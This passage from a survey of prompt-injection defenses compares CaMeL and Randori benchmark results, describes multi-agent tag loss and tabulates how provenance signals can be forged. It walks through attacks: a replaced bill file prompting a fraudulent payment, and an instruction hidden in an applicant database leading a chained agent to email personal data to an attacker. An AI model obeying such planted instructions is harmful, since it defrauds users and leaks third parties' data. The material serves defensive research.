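The task columns cover runs without an attack. The loss may be worth accepting for GPT-4o-mini, since attacks on it succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defense. Claude-Haiku-4.5 already resisted about 98% of the attacks, so it lost 30 points of useful work for a small measured gain. CaMeL's design still offers some assurance against untried attacks, which a good benchmark record doesn't.

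In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its rules turned off and on. Turning them on lowered the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2, and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5, though these figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 tasks. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. With them off, it still blocked 239 of 240 attacks on GPT-5.2 and 378 of 382 on MiMo-v2.5. On this benchmark, most of the protection came from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, while the rules caused much of the loss in completed tasks. The rules would presumably matter more against attacks designed to alter values rather than add steps.

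Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, lets the planning model decide in advance which untrusted values an action may use. It completed 65% to 75% of the tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described. The attacker had replaced the file with a false request, and Randori did as the user asked. CaMeL's designers exclude this kind of attack from their threat model. Origin tags can't distinguish a false bill from a real one when both come from the same untrusted source, but a signature from the billing company would help.

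CaMeL also can't do tasks whose steps are in untrusted text, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the planning model has to read the list to write the program. Users also have to write and maintain the rules. Willison worries that people who face constant requests for approval will start saying yes to everything.

The tags can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2 and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent returned the data, and the second put a summary of it into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. In a larger test, injected instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without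 CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% when the agents passed untrusted data through a separate channel. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channel, though the drop was small for the strongest models.

### The external signals compared

The table includes search rank, links and agreement from the previous section, and the dates that archives record. The last row describes a limit on actions based on where each value came from, which is an external signal.

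| Signal | What it proves | What forging it takes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search rank | A search engine placed the page above others for this query | Outranking the competing pages, which is easy on obscure topics | False pages that rank well and accurate pages that don't |
| Links from other sites | Other pages point to this one | Buying links, or creating new pages if every link counts | New reports, and false pages on trusted sites |
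| Agreement among documents | Several documents give the same answer | Planting enough documents to win the vote | Errors that honest writers copied, and true reports that nobody has confirmed |
| Date recorded by an archive | The text existed by that date | Breaking into the archive, or publishing early and waiting | Whether the text is true or still current |
| Digital signature | Someone with a particular key signed this exact text | Stealing the key or having an insider sign | Mistakes and lies by the signer, and anything unsigned |
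| Citation that the system looks up and reads | The cited work exists and supports the claim | Publishing a fake work where the search will find it | Errors in the cited work, and studies that contradict it |
| Quotation matched word for word | The words appear in the source | Altering the source, or planting a fake one | Context that the writer left out |
| Execution record | A particular step ran for a particular subject | Stealing the key or controlling the agent's trusted code | The result of the step, later changes, and decisions that the check doesn't cover |
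| Origin tags with limits on actions | Where a value came from, as far as the system tracked it | Finding a place where the system drops the tag | False answers that trigger no restricted action, and false data that the user asked the agent to follow |
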